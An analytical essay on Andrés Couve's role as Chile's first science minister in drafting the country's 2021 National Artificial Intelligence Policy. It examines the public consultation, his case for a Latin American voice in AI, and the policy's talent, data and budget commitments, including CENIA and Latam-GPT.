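# Andrés Couve and Chile's First National AI Policy

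## Andrés Couve, the science ministry and the drafting of the policy

In 2021, the government of President Sebastián Piñera adopted Chile's first National Artificial Intelligence Policy, which sets out what the country should do by 2031 to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) and deal with its legal and social effects. A companion action plan lists the initiatives, responsible bodies and deadlines. Andrés Couve, a neuroscientist, led the work as the first head of the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, known as MinCiencia.

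The ministry took its simplest definition of AI from the University of Montreal: computing techniques that let a machine perform tasks that usually require intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. It treated AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through many parts of the economy and society. The science ministry therefore wrote about schools, jobs, consumer protection and intellectual property as well as research.

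### Couve and the new ministry

Couve, born in 1968, studied biology at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Couve, 2023) lists a doctoral programme in cell biology at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York from 1992 to 1997 and a postdoctoral fellowship at University College London from 1997 to 2003. He joined the University of Chile as an assistant professor in 2005 and became a full professor in 2012, according to *Andrés Oscar Couve Correa*, his profile at ANID, the state research agency. His research concerns how nerve cells move material along their branches, and AI was outside his field. He directed the Biomedical Neuroscience Institute, a Chilean research centre, from 2010 to 2018, and sat on a presidential committee on science and technology in 2015.

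Couve took over a new ministry. The law creating it was published in the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2018), on 13 August 2018, and Piñera appointed Couve that December. Chemistry World's *Long awaited head installed at Chile's new science ministry* dates the appointment to 17 December and describes researchers as hopeful, only weeks after they had warned the president about cuts to science funding. As minister, Couve signed the decree that appointed his deputy, the cell biologist Carolina Torrealba, as undersecretary from 9 September 2019 (Diario Oficial, 2019). His term ended when the next president, Gabriel Boric, took office and named Flavio Salazar to the post from 11 March 2022 (Diario Oficial, *Nombra ministros y ministras de Estado en las carteras que indica*, 2022). Couve was minister for a little over three years, from before the work on AI began until after the policy came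 out.

For much of the first year, the ministry barely existed. MinCiencia's management report, *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, dates the start of the undersecretariat, which does the ministry's daily work, to 1 October 2019. At the end of that year it had 34 staff and nine people on fee contracts. The same officials were turning the old research commission, CONICYT, into the National Agency for Research and Development (ANID) and writing a national science policy that the law required.

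### From a survey of the state to a decree

Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) contains the full text of the policy, including the ministry's own account of the drafting. In the first half of 2019, MinCiencia worked with the economy ministry and the General Secretariat of the Presidency on two preliminary exercises. They compared other governments' published AI strategies, most of them from the northern hemisphere, an imbalance Couve later used in an argument of his own. They also searched the Chilean public services for AI projects and found more than 30, some in design and others already running.

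Couve took the results to Piñera, who told the ministry to write a national policy and an action plan. The Chilean government dated this request to August 2019 in a submission to WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

A second effort was under way in the Senate, where the committee on future challenges, led by Senator Guido Girardi, had asked a group of academics to make the case for a strategy. The result was Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), subtitled "the urgency of developing a strategy". About a hundred experts had worked on it for seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from AC3E, a research centre to which several of them belonged. The senators gave the document to Piñera in September. Cifuentes (2019), in *Tres científicos analizan la irrupción de la inteligencia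 artificial*, interviewed three scientists from the group that had met the president. They compared the arrival of AI to a tsunami and thought Chile was far from ready for it. One of them, the engineer José Rodríguez, argued that scientists' enthusiasm was not enough, since in every other country the government had developed the policy and the president had led it.

It is a little unclear how much the senators' work prompted the policy. Andrea Rodríguez, in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*, names the Senate diagnosis as one of the reasons for the government's request. But according to the official dates, Piñera made the request about a month before he received the finished report. By then the committee had been working for months, so the government may well have known what the committee would recommend.

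The ministry brought the two efforts together in its expert committee. *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the draft by Arancibia, Ávila and colleagues that later went out for comment, explains that Couve convened ten experts in September 2019 and then added two academics who had led the Senate's work. (The final text is inconsistent, since it describes twelve initial experts and two additions but lists only twelve names.) Computer scientists and engineers made up about half the group. The others included two economists, a lawyer at the Ford Foundation, the physicist César Hidalgo and María Paz Hermosilla, who directed a university laboratory on public-sector innovation. Aisén Etcheverry, then the director of ANID, was also a member. She later became science minister under Boric and, as Mediabanco reported, reconvened the group in 2023 with some new members.

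These experts offered ideas and reviewed the proposal, according to Andrea Rodríguez, who was one of them. José Guridi coordinated the small team inside the ministry that wrote the policy. An interministerial team linked this team to the other ministries and public services, more of which joined as the work went on.

The policy was originally due to launch in April 2020, according to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in that organisation's database of AI policies. After mass protests began in Chile in October 2019 and the COVID-19 pandemic followed, the government moved the launch to early 2021, but it missed that date too. According to the entry, the delay made broad public participation possible, which seems right, as almost all of the participation took place in 2020. But Andrea Rodríguez expected the pandemic to leave the state short of money for whatever the policy proposed.

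During the delay, in October 2020, the ministry published its national science policy. MinCiencia (2023) presents the AI policy as a way of carrying out the part of the science policy called "Future", which concerns anticipating change. Work on AI had begun more than a year earlier, so the science policy gave an existing project a formal place in the government's plans.

On 24 June 2021, a committee of ministers agreed to propose the policy to the president and to oversee its execution. Decree 20, which approves the policy, is dated 20 September, and the gazette published it on 3 December. Couve launched the policy and its action plan on 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, eighteen months after the original date and less than five months before he left office. In remarks there quoted by Semanario Local, he said the policy was meant to help citizens understand both the advantages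 and the risks of AI. He also said it showed that his ministry could anticipate change and steer the country's development, as well as fund research.

### Who took part

The ministry made public participation central to how it presented the policy. It had done much the same with the national science policy, saying that the process mattered as much as the result. It counted a broad range of activities as participation. First it published a tentative table of contents for the AI policy and invited anyone to contribute. It then held meetings in every region and accepted material from "self-convened" meetings, which people organised themselves. It also ran a series of webinars. After these steps, it put a full draft out for consultation from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021.

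The ministry described the webinars and meetings as places where people could both learn about AI and help shape ideas about it, without being lectured from above. By this standard, someone who logged on to hear a talk was as much a participant as someone who sent in detailed comments. The figures in the decree show how much the number of participants depends on this definition.

| Activity | People | Share of the sum |
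|---|---|---|
| Open call for contributions | more than 1,300 | 18% |
| Regional meetings | 400 | 6% |
| 15 webinars | more than 5,300 | 74% |
| Consultation on the draft | 209 | 3% |
| Sum | about 7,200 | |

Officials gave two different totals for participation. In its report on the consultation, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), MinCiencia claimed more than 7,000 participants from the expert committee, the interministerial group, the self-convened meetings and the regional meetings, without mentioning the webinars. The published counts for this stage come to only about 1,700 without the webinar audience, so the ministry must have included it. The decree's preamble gives a total of more than 8,000 for 69 regional meetings, 70 self-convened meetings and the webinars.

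That is about 800 more than the sum of the items in the same decree. The self-convened meetings may explain the difference, since the decree gives no separate headcount for them and about eleven people at each would be enough. The sum could also count people more than once if they attended several webinars, or attended one and answered the open call. The safest reading is that the ministry recorded between 7,000 and 8,000 attendances and contributions. Webinar audiences make up about three quarters of the itemised sum and two thirds of the higher total.

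Even without the self-convened groups, about 1,900 people answered the call, sat in a regional meeting or commented on the draft, compared with 1,027 in the ministry's 2019 process for the national science policy. For the 2024 update of the AI policy, Semanario Local reported more than 300 people in workshops in six regions and more than 600 in the online consultation. The 2021 process held meetings in more regions, but the later government got about three times as many people to respond to a draft. Arancibia and colleagues had called the first stage of participation unprecedented among the world's AI strategies, but the ministry dropped that sentence from the final text.

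The 209 people and organisations who answered the consultation were the only members of the public who could react to specific wording, so they matter more than their number suggests. They were far from representative of Chile. Men made up 71.3% of them and women 21.1%, and 50.7% lived in the Santiago Metropolitan Region. In all, 58.9% had a postgraduate degree (37.8% had a master's as their highest qualification and 21.1% a doctorate), while 1.5% had technical training, complete or not. Nobody answered from Antofagasta, O'Higgins or Maule. This is roughly the group one would expect to read a long policy draft over the summer holidays, so the consultation is better evidence of what interested professionals thought than of public opinion. To its credit, the ministry published this breakdown and posted the detailed results online.

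### What the consultation changed

Respondents could rate their agreement with each proposal and add comments. The ratings were not very informative because most respondents agreed with the draft. At least 80% agreed with each of its principles, and 87% agreed with its general objective. The comments had more effect, most visibly in the part of the policy on enabling factors, which are the talent, technological infrastructure and data needed to build or use AI.

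The draft listed infrastructure first, then talent, then data. MinCiencia said this order had not implied a ranking, but acknowledged that respondents had read it as one and had objected to putting buying equipment ahead of people's skills. It agreed with them because trained people would let Chile supply solutions instead of only consuming technology. It then moved talent to the front to show that it was a priority.

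The ministry also added objectives to this part. One was to train all workers to use and understand AI, whereas the draft had focused on schools, technical colleges and universities. Two others committed the state to keep forecasting what specialists and what computing capacity the country would need. The ministry also added a promise to advance the pending reform of the personal data law. Changes elsewhere were smaller and included indicators to measure the use of AI and incentives for energy efficiency.

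The third part of the policy, on ethics, law and socioeconomic effects, changed less. MinCiencia reported mostly clarifications and changes of emphasis there, and nothing comparable to the reordering of the enabling factors. On governance, the ministry made the ethical dilemmas more specific and put more emphasis on transparency and Chile's role in Latin America. It linked forecasts of job losses more closely to training. In response to suggestions about the passage on protecting workers from automation, it said more about the benefits of AI and stressed new jobs in science and technology, though this would not clearly help the workers affected. It also clarified the role of regulation in online commerce, revised the passages on intellectual property, accepted two suggestions on cybersecurity and strengthened the measures to bring women into AI research.

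The draft had six principles and the decree has four. In the consultation report, the ministry announced that it would merge the principles of safe AI, inclusive AI and AI in society under inclusion, but the decree puts much of the material on secure data and algorithms in its first principle, on people's wellbeing. The ministry also said it would move sustainable development into the objective. The decree includes it there but also keeps it as a principle. The two documents came out within weeks of each other, and only the decree has legal standing where they differ.

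The largest change in wording was to the general objective. The draft aimed to empower the country to use and develop AI and to encourage debate about its ethical dilemmas and consequences. The final objective mentions neither empowerment nor debate and aims instead to put Chile at the forefront. MinCiencia described the revision only as a matter of presentation that combined a separate mission and vision. The earlier idea still appears elsewhere, such as in the preamble of the decree and Couve's speech at the launch.

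### The objective, the principles and the axes

The final policy's objective is to place Chile at the forefront of AI and of international collaboration on it by 2031, a year later than in the draft. A system of research, development and innovation is to create new capacities in business, universities and the state. Principles of opportunity and responsibility are to guide those capacities so that they contribute to sustainable development and improve people's quality of life.

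The four principles apply to the whole policy:

- AI centred on people's wellbeing, respect for human rights and security.
- AI for sustainable development.
- Inclusive AI, which covers discrimination, known biases in data, open deliberation and differences between regions.
- Globalised and evolving AI, under which Chile follows the international agreements it has signed, such as the OECD's principles on AI, while keeping to a path of its own that it revises constantly.

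The proposals fall into three parts, which the ministry called axes. The first is enabling factors. The second, development and adoption, concerns the universities, companies, public bodies and civil society groups that create or use AI, and covers topics from basic research to better public services. The third covers ethics, law and regulation, and socioeconomic effects. The ministry called it probably the most heterogeneous of the three, and its topics include privacy, intellectual property, gender, cybersecurity and the labour market.

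## Couve's case for a Latin American voice in AI

Couve mainly argued that AI's decisions should reflect the values of the country using it, and that Latin America had so far had too little say in what those values would be. He made this argument briefly to a newspaper on the day he launched the policy. The ministry made it at greater length in the policy, with figures on who had written the world's AI principles and how much the region stood to gain from the technology.

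### What Couve said, and when

When the consultation began in December 2020, Couve spoke about consensus and did not mention Latin America. InvestChile's *Chile to have a National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) includes his statement, in which he noted that AI had been part of most people's lives for some time, so the country needed a strategy for it. He wanted the policy to address ethical dilemmas as well as economic opportunities. He also wanted the public and private sectors, universities and civil society to agree on it, so that future governments would update it and carry it out.

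Couve made the regional argument in a newspaper interview published on the morning of 28 October 2021. He said that the northern hemisphere had led the discussion of AI and that a southern view was missing, one that would include "our idiosyncrasy and our own culture". (The Spanish *idiosincrasia* means the character and habits that distinguish a people, without the English hint of oddity.) He added that AI was going to make decisions and that these had to reflect the country's values. At the launch itself, he spoke more generally, saying in remarks carried by Radio Antillanca that the policy would help Chile build the capacity to develop AI and use it responsibly.

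Couve seems to have said little in public about AI since he left office in March 2022. In *Andrés Couve*, Bravo (2025) describes Couve's book *La liebre y el compás* (2024) as a discussion of the importance of science in society. In the interview that follows, Couve talked mostly about work across disciplines. He came closest to AI when he recalled a disagreement inside the government during the pandemic. Some officials wanted to keep health data internal, while he wanted to open it completely so that anyone could check the conclusions and reproduce the models.

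The Clinic's *Andrés Couve* (2026) covers a podcast in which Couve defended the science ministry after President José Antonio Kast questioned spending on university research. Couve argued that a country had to coordinate research and give it strategic direction at the highest political level, as well as fund it. He had made much the same claim for his ministry at the launch of the AI policy. The case for a Latin American voice, however, rests on his October 2021 remarks and on the policy.

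### The steps of the argument

Couve never laid the argument out formally. With the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will make decisions that affect people.
2. Such decisions depend on values, because someone has to choose what a system should aim for and which mistakes matter most.
3. People in the northern hemisphere have led the debate about which values should guide AI.
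4. Chile's values or circumstances differ enough from theirs that some decisions ought to come out differently.
5. Chile should therefore take part in the debate and use systems that reflect its own values.

The first and third steps are close to Couve's own words. The second follows from a definition the ministry took from the OECD, in which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The people who define those objectives bring their values to them.

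The argument depends heavily on its fourth step, which Couve left unstated. If Chileans want the same things from AI as Canadians or Germans do, rules written in the north might still suit them. The conclusion also combines two separate demands, since a country could have a seat in every international discussion and still use systems that don't reflect its preferences.

One version of the argument omits the fourth step. People can reasonably expect a say in rules that will govern them, even if they would have chosen the same rules. The ministry used both versions. It quoted a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural and scientific agency. In the draft, UNESCO complained that Latin America, Africa and other regions had too small a part in the debate, and warned that the debate might neglect local knowledge and ethical pluralism as a result.

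### The evidence on who wrote the principles

In the text published by Diario Oficial, the ministry cited two surveys to support the claim about northern leadership. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, identified 36 sets of AI principles, two of them from Latin America. Jobin and colleagues (2019) analysed 84 documents containing ethical guidelines and found none from Latin America or Africa.

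These counts support the third step well, though they are inexact. The smaller survey found two Latin American documents and the larger one found none, so either those two appeared later or the larger survey missed them. Neither count shows that the northern documents contain values Latin Americans would reject.

Couve's claim that the southern view was missing also needs some qualification. The launch release in Radio Antillanca acknowledged that Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia had recently presented their own AI strategies. But a national strategy mainly sets out what one government intends to do at home, so even several of them could have little influence on the principles other countries adopt.

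The ministry's economic premise was that emerging countries would gain much less from AI than rich ones. It cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would make world GDP 14% higher in 2030, and wrote that Latin America and the Caribbean would receive only 5.4% of this increase. The ministry appears to have misread PwC's 2017 report, in which 5.4% is the expected gain in Latin America's own GDP, worth about half a trillion dollars. PwC put the worldwide gain at 15.7 trillion dollars, so the region's share would be nearer 3%, which strengthens the ministry's point.

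The ministry paired this with a more hopeful estimate from the Inter-American Development Bank that AI could add one percentage point to Chile's growth for every three points of growth up to 2035. Both figures are reasons to hurry to build and adopt AI, but they have little bearing on whose values it should follow. A government that cared only about growth might do best to import foreign systems quickly.

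### Are Chile's values different?

Chile had already signed up to the OECD's recommendations on AI, which the ministry described as the first international standard in the field. Most of their five principles reappear in some form among the policy's four.

| OECD principle | Nearest match in the policy's principles |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing | People's wellbeing; sustainable development |
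| Human-centred values and fairness | Human rights; no discrimination |
| Transparency and explainability | Part of inclusive AI |
| Robustness, security and safety | Secure data and algorithms |
| Accountability | No separate entry |

The OECD also advises governments to invest in AI research, support a digital ecosystem, create favourable policies, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The policy addresses all five areas too.

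None of the four principles contains a value that sets Chile apart from the OECD. The closest is "globalised and evolving AI", under which the ministry warned that the global discussion of ethical dilemmas could conflict with local realities. It gave no example of such a conflict. It also promised "a path of its own" that would not necessarily be the one northern countries follow, but did not explain whether this path or Chile's international commitments would take priority if the two conflicted.

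In the ministry's defence, principles this general leave most of the hard choices open. Two countries can both value privacy and still disagree about how much of it to give up for a more effective public service. The ministry mentioned this trade-off and the moral dilemmas that self-driving cars raise in fatal accidents, and argued that such questions have no single answer and need a local political debate. It also pointed to a local condition that does affect these choices. Social protection in Chile depends on having a job, so workers who lose theirs to automation stand to lose that protection as well as their wages. The principle of inclusive AI adds a concern for indigenous peoples.

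This is a good argument for letting Chile apply shared principles in its own way, but a weaker one for the idea, suggested by Couve's word *idiosincrasia*, that Chile has distinct values that northern documents leave out. The consultation doesn't settle whether it does, because most respondents simply agreed with the draft's principles. Asking people to decide concrete cases, such as whether a hospital or a welfare office should use a particular algorithm, would have been a better way to find out where Chileans differ.

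### Buying AI as a black box

Most countries will buy much of their AI from abroad, after its developers have chosen the data and objectives. Juan Velásquez raised this problem in the same newspaper article as Couve. Velásquez is an industrial engineering professor at the University of Chile, and Arancibia and colleagues list him among the policy's experts. He said Chile had to decide what position it wanted, and that one option was to buy the technology as *cajas negras*, or black boxes, whose workings the buyer cannot see. He compared this to the country's continued dependence on drill bits to extract minerals, but thought Chile still had time to do better because it had skilled professionals and some natural advantages, such as astronomy.

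Velásquez also said that the work would achieve nothing without a budget and someone to lead it, preferably the president. According to Salud Digital (2021), the government announced public investment of 26 billion pesos for 185 initiatives between 2021 and 2030. That averages about 140 million pesos per initiative, which might pay for training courses or a pilot project but would not end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

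The state still has some influence as a buyer, because it can refuse systems whose suppliers will not explain them. The ministry proposed transparency standards for algorithms in public use. It also proposed incentives for public bodies to buy systems developed in Chile, arguing that these would fit national conditions better. But Chile has only about 20 million people, and a large foreign company may choose to lose such a customer rather than redesign a product for it. This is probably the best practical reason for Couve to speak of the south and not only of Chile. In the policy, the ministry likewise called it crucial to bring Latin American positions closer together so that the region could influence international decisions.

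Another option is to build a system in the region, as researchers later tried to do with Latam-GPT, a language model trained on Latin American material. Álvaro Soto, who sat on the policy's expert committee and directs CENIA, the national AI centre, told SpaceDaily that foreign models contain Latin American data, but in fairly small proportion. The same report describes ChatGPT's picture of a typical Chilean man in a poncho in front of the Andes. The example supports Couve's general worry that systems made elsewhere will misrepresent people in Chile, but it is evidence only about stereotypes. A model could draw Chileans accurately and still make decisions about them that they would object to.

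### Who speaks for Chile, and for the region

Couve spoke of the country's values as though Chileans shared them, two years after mass protests had shown how deeply they disagreed about their institutions. Since then, they have come to disagree about AI too. Mozur, a reporter for The New York Times, described researchers in Santiago hurrying to join the AI boom while activists in the district of Cerrillos fought to block the data centres it requires. Government officials, meanwhile, were looking for ways to expand Chile's role without using up scarce resources or alienating the public. It is hard to see which group's views an AI system would have to express to reflect the country's idiosyncrasy.

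The ministry's answer was that Chileans should work out the values together. Under the principle of inclusive AI, it wrote that experts alone could not deal with a general-purpose technology and that the state should deliberate openly. The ministry made a real attempt at this. In *Consideraciones criticas sobre el borrador de la Politica Nacional de IA Chile*, even a critic, the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, congratulated it on inviting comments. But the few people who commented on the draft were not typical of Chileans, so the process could not establish what the country as a whole valued.

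Couve was later more cautious about political agreement. Speaking about the pandemic in the interview with Bravo, he said that a single vision is very difficult to achieve in politics, even within one government. He considered differences of opinion legitimate, although they made work harder in practice. Emergencies were an exception because they gave everyone the same purpose. The same difficulty applies to any attempt to write down a nation's values for machines to follow, though Couve was not talking about AI.

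The ministry wanted Chile to lead Latin America in AI within a decade and to take a leading role in the international debate. To support Chile's credentials, it cited an index of governments' readiness for AI, which ranked Chile 47th in the world and second in Latin America, behind Uruguay. A high ranking may get a government invited to more meetings, but it does not give it authority to speak for Bolivians or Brazilians. Chile can more plausibly claim to add one Latin American voice to a debate that had very few.

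### The risks Couve named

In the October 2021 interview, Couve said the policy covered the risks of interaction between humans and machines and ways to avoid bias in algorithms. He wanted algorithms to be transparent and their decisions explainable. He said the public saw job losses as one of the greatest risks of AI. In response, he proposed working with the labour and economy ministries and with Corfo, the state development agency, on training courses, support for new businesses and ways to certify AI skills.

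All of these risks come from systems that companies and governments were already using or could soon buy. Couve did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI in these remarks, and we can't infer his view of it from them. Under the policy's first principle, the state is to protect critical algorithms whose breach could endanger national security, but this concerns attackers rather than loss of control.

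## Talent, infrastructure and data: the Data Observatory and CENIA

A country that wants AI to reflect its own values needs computing power, usable data, and people who can build AI or at least check the systems it buys. These enabling factors make up the first axis of the 2021 policy, and the second axis, development and adoption, depends on them. Aisén Etcheverry, who ran ANID at the time, told a newspaper on the day of the launch that without connectivity, storage and data, there would be no AI in Chile.

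The policy text in Diario Oficial defines enabling factors as components without which AI can be neither built nor used. This is truer of building AI than of using it. A small company can use a foreign chatbot over the internet without its own data or specialised chips, but it can't train a comparable system or find out why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. A regulator has a similar problem, since it needs specialists who understand the systems it oversees.

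### Targets and starting points

The ministry set most of its targets by comparison with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It aimed for Chile to match or exceed the OECD average by 2031 in AI research and in the number of people with master's degrees and doctorates in the field. It also wanted Chile to become a technology infrastructure hub for the southern hemisphere and to lead Latin America and the Caribbean in AI.

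Chile started with few researchers and little use of data in business. It had about one person working in research and development for every thousand workers, an eighth of the OECD average. The region produced less than 5% of the world's academic publications on AI and less than 1% of AI patents. About 82% of Chileans had internet access, but only 57% of homes had a residential connection, presumably because many people went online by phone. In a government survey, 2.2% of companies analysed data.

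The best-known figure in the policy is a shortage of 65,000 people a year. It comes from Talento Digital, a public-private training programme, and refers to professionals in digital technologies generally. At the launch, Etcheverry presented it as the number of people Chile needed to work in AI, which is a much narrower group. Etcheverry also pointed out that these people might come from outside engineering, since half of those who received ANID's AI scholarships were going into fields such as law, design and communication.

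It will be hard to tell in 2031 whether Chile has met these targets, because the OECD average will have moved and the ministry admitted that Chile had no indicators or baselines for the use of AI. The ministry planned to create them, partly by adding questions on AI to a national survey of businesses. *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026) reports an estimate that 13.5% of Chilean companies now use AI. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.2%, which was for data analysis, and generative AI tools that need almost no preparation became widely available in between.

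### Natural laboratories and the Data Observatory

Chile has some data that no other country can easily collect. The ministry attributed this to the country's "natural laboratories", places whose unusual geography gives scientists an advantage. The main example is the Atacama Desert in the north, which has clear skies. The ministry also meant the ocean and the frozen regions of the south, which yield data on climate change.

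The argument for using these places to develop AI starts with the telescopes, which produce far more data than astronomers can look through. Someone has to write software to store, sort and analyse it. People who learn to do this with images of the sky could later do similar work for a mine or a bank. Their projects would also increase demand for computing in Chile, perhaps enough to attract investment.

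The ministry wanted the Data Observatory to connect these steps. It is a public-private foundation that links organisations that produce large public datasets with people who could use them. The science ministry's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* makes the science and economy ministries responsible for it and gives its starting year as 2019, two years before the policy and during the first year of Couve's ministry. The Data Observatory therefore did not result from the AI policy, although Couve's ministry later included it in a national plan. The policy is inconsistent on this point, since it counts the Data Observatory as part of Chile's existing infrastructure but then lists its creation as a future commitment.

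The step from astronomy to industry is the weakest part of the argument. Astronomical data is good material for training people because it is plentiful and raises no privacy concerns, and skills in handling large datasets will carry over to other fields. But a hospital that wants to use AI still needs patient records, which are harder to obtain, share and protect. The ministry acknowledged that the state's own data needed improvement, since public bodies used the national open data portal only partially and sporadically.

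The Data Observatory was unlikely to make Chile less dependent on foreign technology companies. In the action plan, officials hoped that initiatives like it would create enough demand for data processing to attract global infrastructure providers. This dependence matters less if the terms let Chile copy public datasets to another provider at a reasonable cost, because it can then change supplier. But very large datasets may cost too much to move.

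The same problem affects the goal of becoming a hub. The OECD's entry on Chile's *Proceso de participación para contribuir con la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* describes a later government plan, for 2024 to 2030, to make the country a regional hub for data centres. Data centres bring investment, but their owners may use them mainly to serve customers elsewhere, and having a foreign company's servers nearby doesn't by itself make computing cheaper for a researcher in Santiago.

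### CENIA

CENIA began in 2021, when university researchers won funding through a call for proposals from ANID. Couve's ministry, which oversaw ANID, deserves some credit for the public money. The researchers developed the centre and have run it since. Its director, Álvaro Soto, is an academic at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile.

The action plan does not mention CENIA. Its closest entry is a proposal, unconfirmed at the time, for a publicly funded AI research institute under Chile's Millennium programme, to start in 2022. CENIA does much of what the ministry wanted such an institute to do, and Soto worked on both the centre and the policy, but CENIA was not a product of the action plan.

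In *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*, a TVN interview from December 2025, Soto divided the centre's work into research, technology transfer and public engagement. He also discussed Chile's shortages of computing power and data. CENIA is the editorial partner of the interview series, so this is more the centre's view of itself than an outside assessment.

The transfer work is meant to increase the low use of AI in business. Radio Infinita's *Gerente General CENIA* (2026) quotes the centre's general manager, Rodrigo Duran, as saying that it opened the way for companies to benefit from AI. This fits the second axis well. The ministry had found that company directors often knew little about AI, and that some organisations felt they had to adopt it even when it did nothing for their goals. It would therefore also be useful if the centre could advise companies against buying AI systems that didn't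 serve their goals.

### Latam-GPT

CENIA's most ambitious project is Latam-GPT, a large language model, or a system that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Linna (2026) describes it in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* as an open source model developed in Chile to counter the linguistic biases and cultural limitations of existing models. It is the most direct attempt so far to address Couve's complaint that AI lacked a southern view, although he had left office long before its launch.

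Open models partly address the worry about buying AI as a black box. A university or public body can download one, run it on its own machines, adapt it and test it without asking a supplier's permission. But even with access to every number inside a language model, researchers can still struggle to explain a particular answer.

According to the OECD, the Latam-GPT project also supports regional datasets, tests for evaluating models, technical infrastructure and specialised training. These may be more valuable than the model itself, because large companies replace their models every few months and a regional centre will find it hard to keep up. Good tests of how well a model handles Latin American languages, history and institutions would remain useful for years, and Chilean officials could apply them to any system they were thinking of buying.

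For the same reason, outsiders should help to run the tests. A developer that writes its own tests may unintentionally concentrate on what its model does well. The fairest comparison would give Latam-GPT and leading foreign models the same regional questions and the same ordinary tasks, such as summarising a Chilean court ruling. If the foreign models did better on both, the case for Latam-GPT would rest on control, training and research, not on the quality of its answers.

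In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) used the launch to ask what the region should prioritise in technical innovation. The question is fair, because money and computing time spent on a language model cannot be spent on other things. A health ministry might gain more from clean, well-organised records than from a chatbot that understands Chilean slang.

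Computing power is the hardest limit to get around. Nogales reports that Chile has 2.1% of the region's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers generally use to train large models. Its share of the region's population is about 3%. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) puts Brazil's share at 87.7% of the GPUs and 92% of the region's processing capacity, and Germany's capacity at 29 times Brazil's. Chile can lead the development of a regional model, but it would probably need Brazilian or other foreign computers to train a very large one.

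### The action plan and its money

Radio Antillanca reported that the action plan has 185 initiatives under 70 priority actions, but the numbering in the published plan stops at 184. The plan lists one entry, on placing people with doctorates in technology companies, twice, once as work under way and once as a recommendation.

The status of each initiative matters more than the total number. "Recommended" means that people who helped draft the policy had proposed an initiative, but the body that would carry it out had not confirmed it.

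| Status | Enabling factors | Development and adoption | Ethics, law and socioeconomic effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 39 | 32 | 38 | 109 |
| Confirmed | 0 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Under way | 24 | 11 | 2 | 37 |
| Completed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 65 | 48 | 71 | 184 |

59% of the initiatives were proposals without a confirmed owner. Couve acknowledged this on the day of the launch, saying that some initiatives were recommendations and others were already in progress. Much of the work under way on enabling factors consisted of telecommunications projects, such as the 5G network and about 9,000 kilometres of fibre-optic lines. These would be useful for AI, but the government had many other reasons to build them.

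The policy had promised deadlines, but the plan almost always gives only a starting year. For example, the economy ministry and the National Statistics Institute had begun adding AI questions to the business survey in 2021. The plan only recommended that the science ministry and ANID start a register of Chile's AI infrastructure and the demand for it in 2022. Most of the other recommendations were also due to start in 2022, so they fell largely to the government that replaced Couve's in March that year.

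On launch day, Juan Velásquez had seen the danger of tying the work to one government. He wanted it to become a policy of the state, and he also called for a budget and a leader.

He was largely right about the budget. The 26 billion pesos that the government had announced for about ten years were worth roughly 32 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time, or a little over 3 million dollars a year. The Spanish release writes the sum with a dollar sign, the usual symbol for Chilean pesos, so it is easy to misread. The sum can hardly cover the fibre and 5G networks as well, so it probably refers to the smaller initiatives.

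Duran reports in *Finding possibilities to apply artificial intelligence in an existing research financing ecosystem* that the Chilean state spent 648 million dollars on research and development in 2021, about 200 times the yearly amount announced for AI. Public and private spending together still came to just 0.36% of GDP, against an OECD average of 2.68%. To reach the OECD average in AI research, a country with so little money for research would have to favour AI heavily over other fields. Instead, 87% of Chile's public research money went to projects on topics the researchers chose themselves.

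According to this account, written in early 2024, every enabling factor was still in short supply. Chile had no large national computing facilities open to all academics, and the price of computing was rising. Companies were hiring specialists away from universities by offering better pay. Funding for postgraduate study in Chile had grown by 15% since 2019, but funding for study abroad had fallen by 12%, which was a problem because there were few good local programmes in the field. The state had begun an open access policy for publicly funded research data in 2022, but academics were reluctant to share their data and had no common formats for it.

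As head of CENIA, Duran has an interest in more money for AI research. Some of the supporting figures date from 2021 to 2023, so things may have improved. But the comparison with the OECD doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and later evidence supports the same conclusion. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports that Brazil and Colombia are the only countries in the region with a budget to carry out their national AI strategies. Five years after the launch, Chile still lacked the budget Velásquez had asked for.

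The policy did better on his other conditions. A committee of ministers oversees it and the science ministry coordinates the work, so it has a leader, though not the president. It has also survived two changes of government. Boric's administration updated it in 2024. In November 2026, under President Kast, the science ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI to help public bodies adopt AI, train civil servants and support local start-ups. OpenAI said the agreement builds on the policy and its action plan.

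Velásquez might not welcome this kind of continuity. Training and advice could help Chile overcome its skills shortage, but a company that trains officials to use AI is likely to teach them with its own products. A United States government programme to promote AI exports also supports the agreement. A month earlier, at the presentation of a regional index that CENIA helps compile, the organisers had urged Latin American countries to work together and avoid depending on the technology giants, as TeleSemana reported.

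### Chile's place in the Latin American AI Index

That index is the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, or ILIA. Its fourth edition, published on 20 October 2026, covers 20 countries. Chile, which has led every edition, came first with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. Colombia was fourth with 56.8, according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*.

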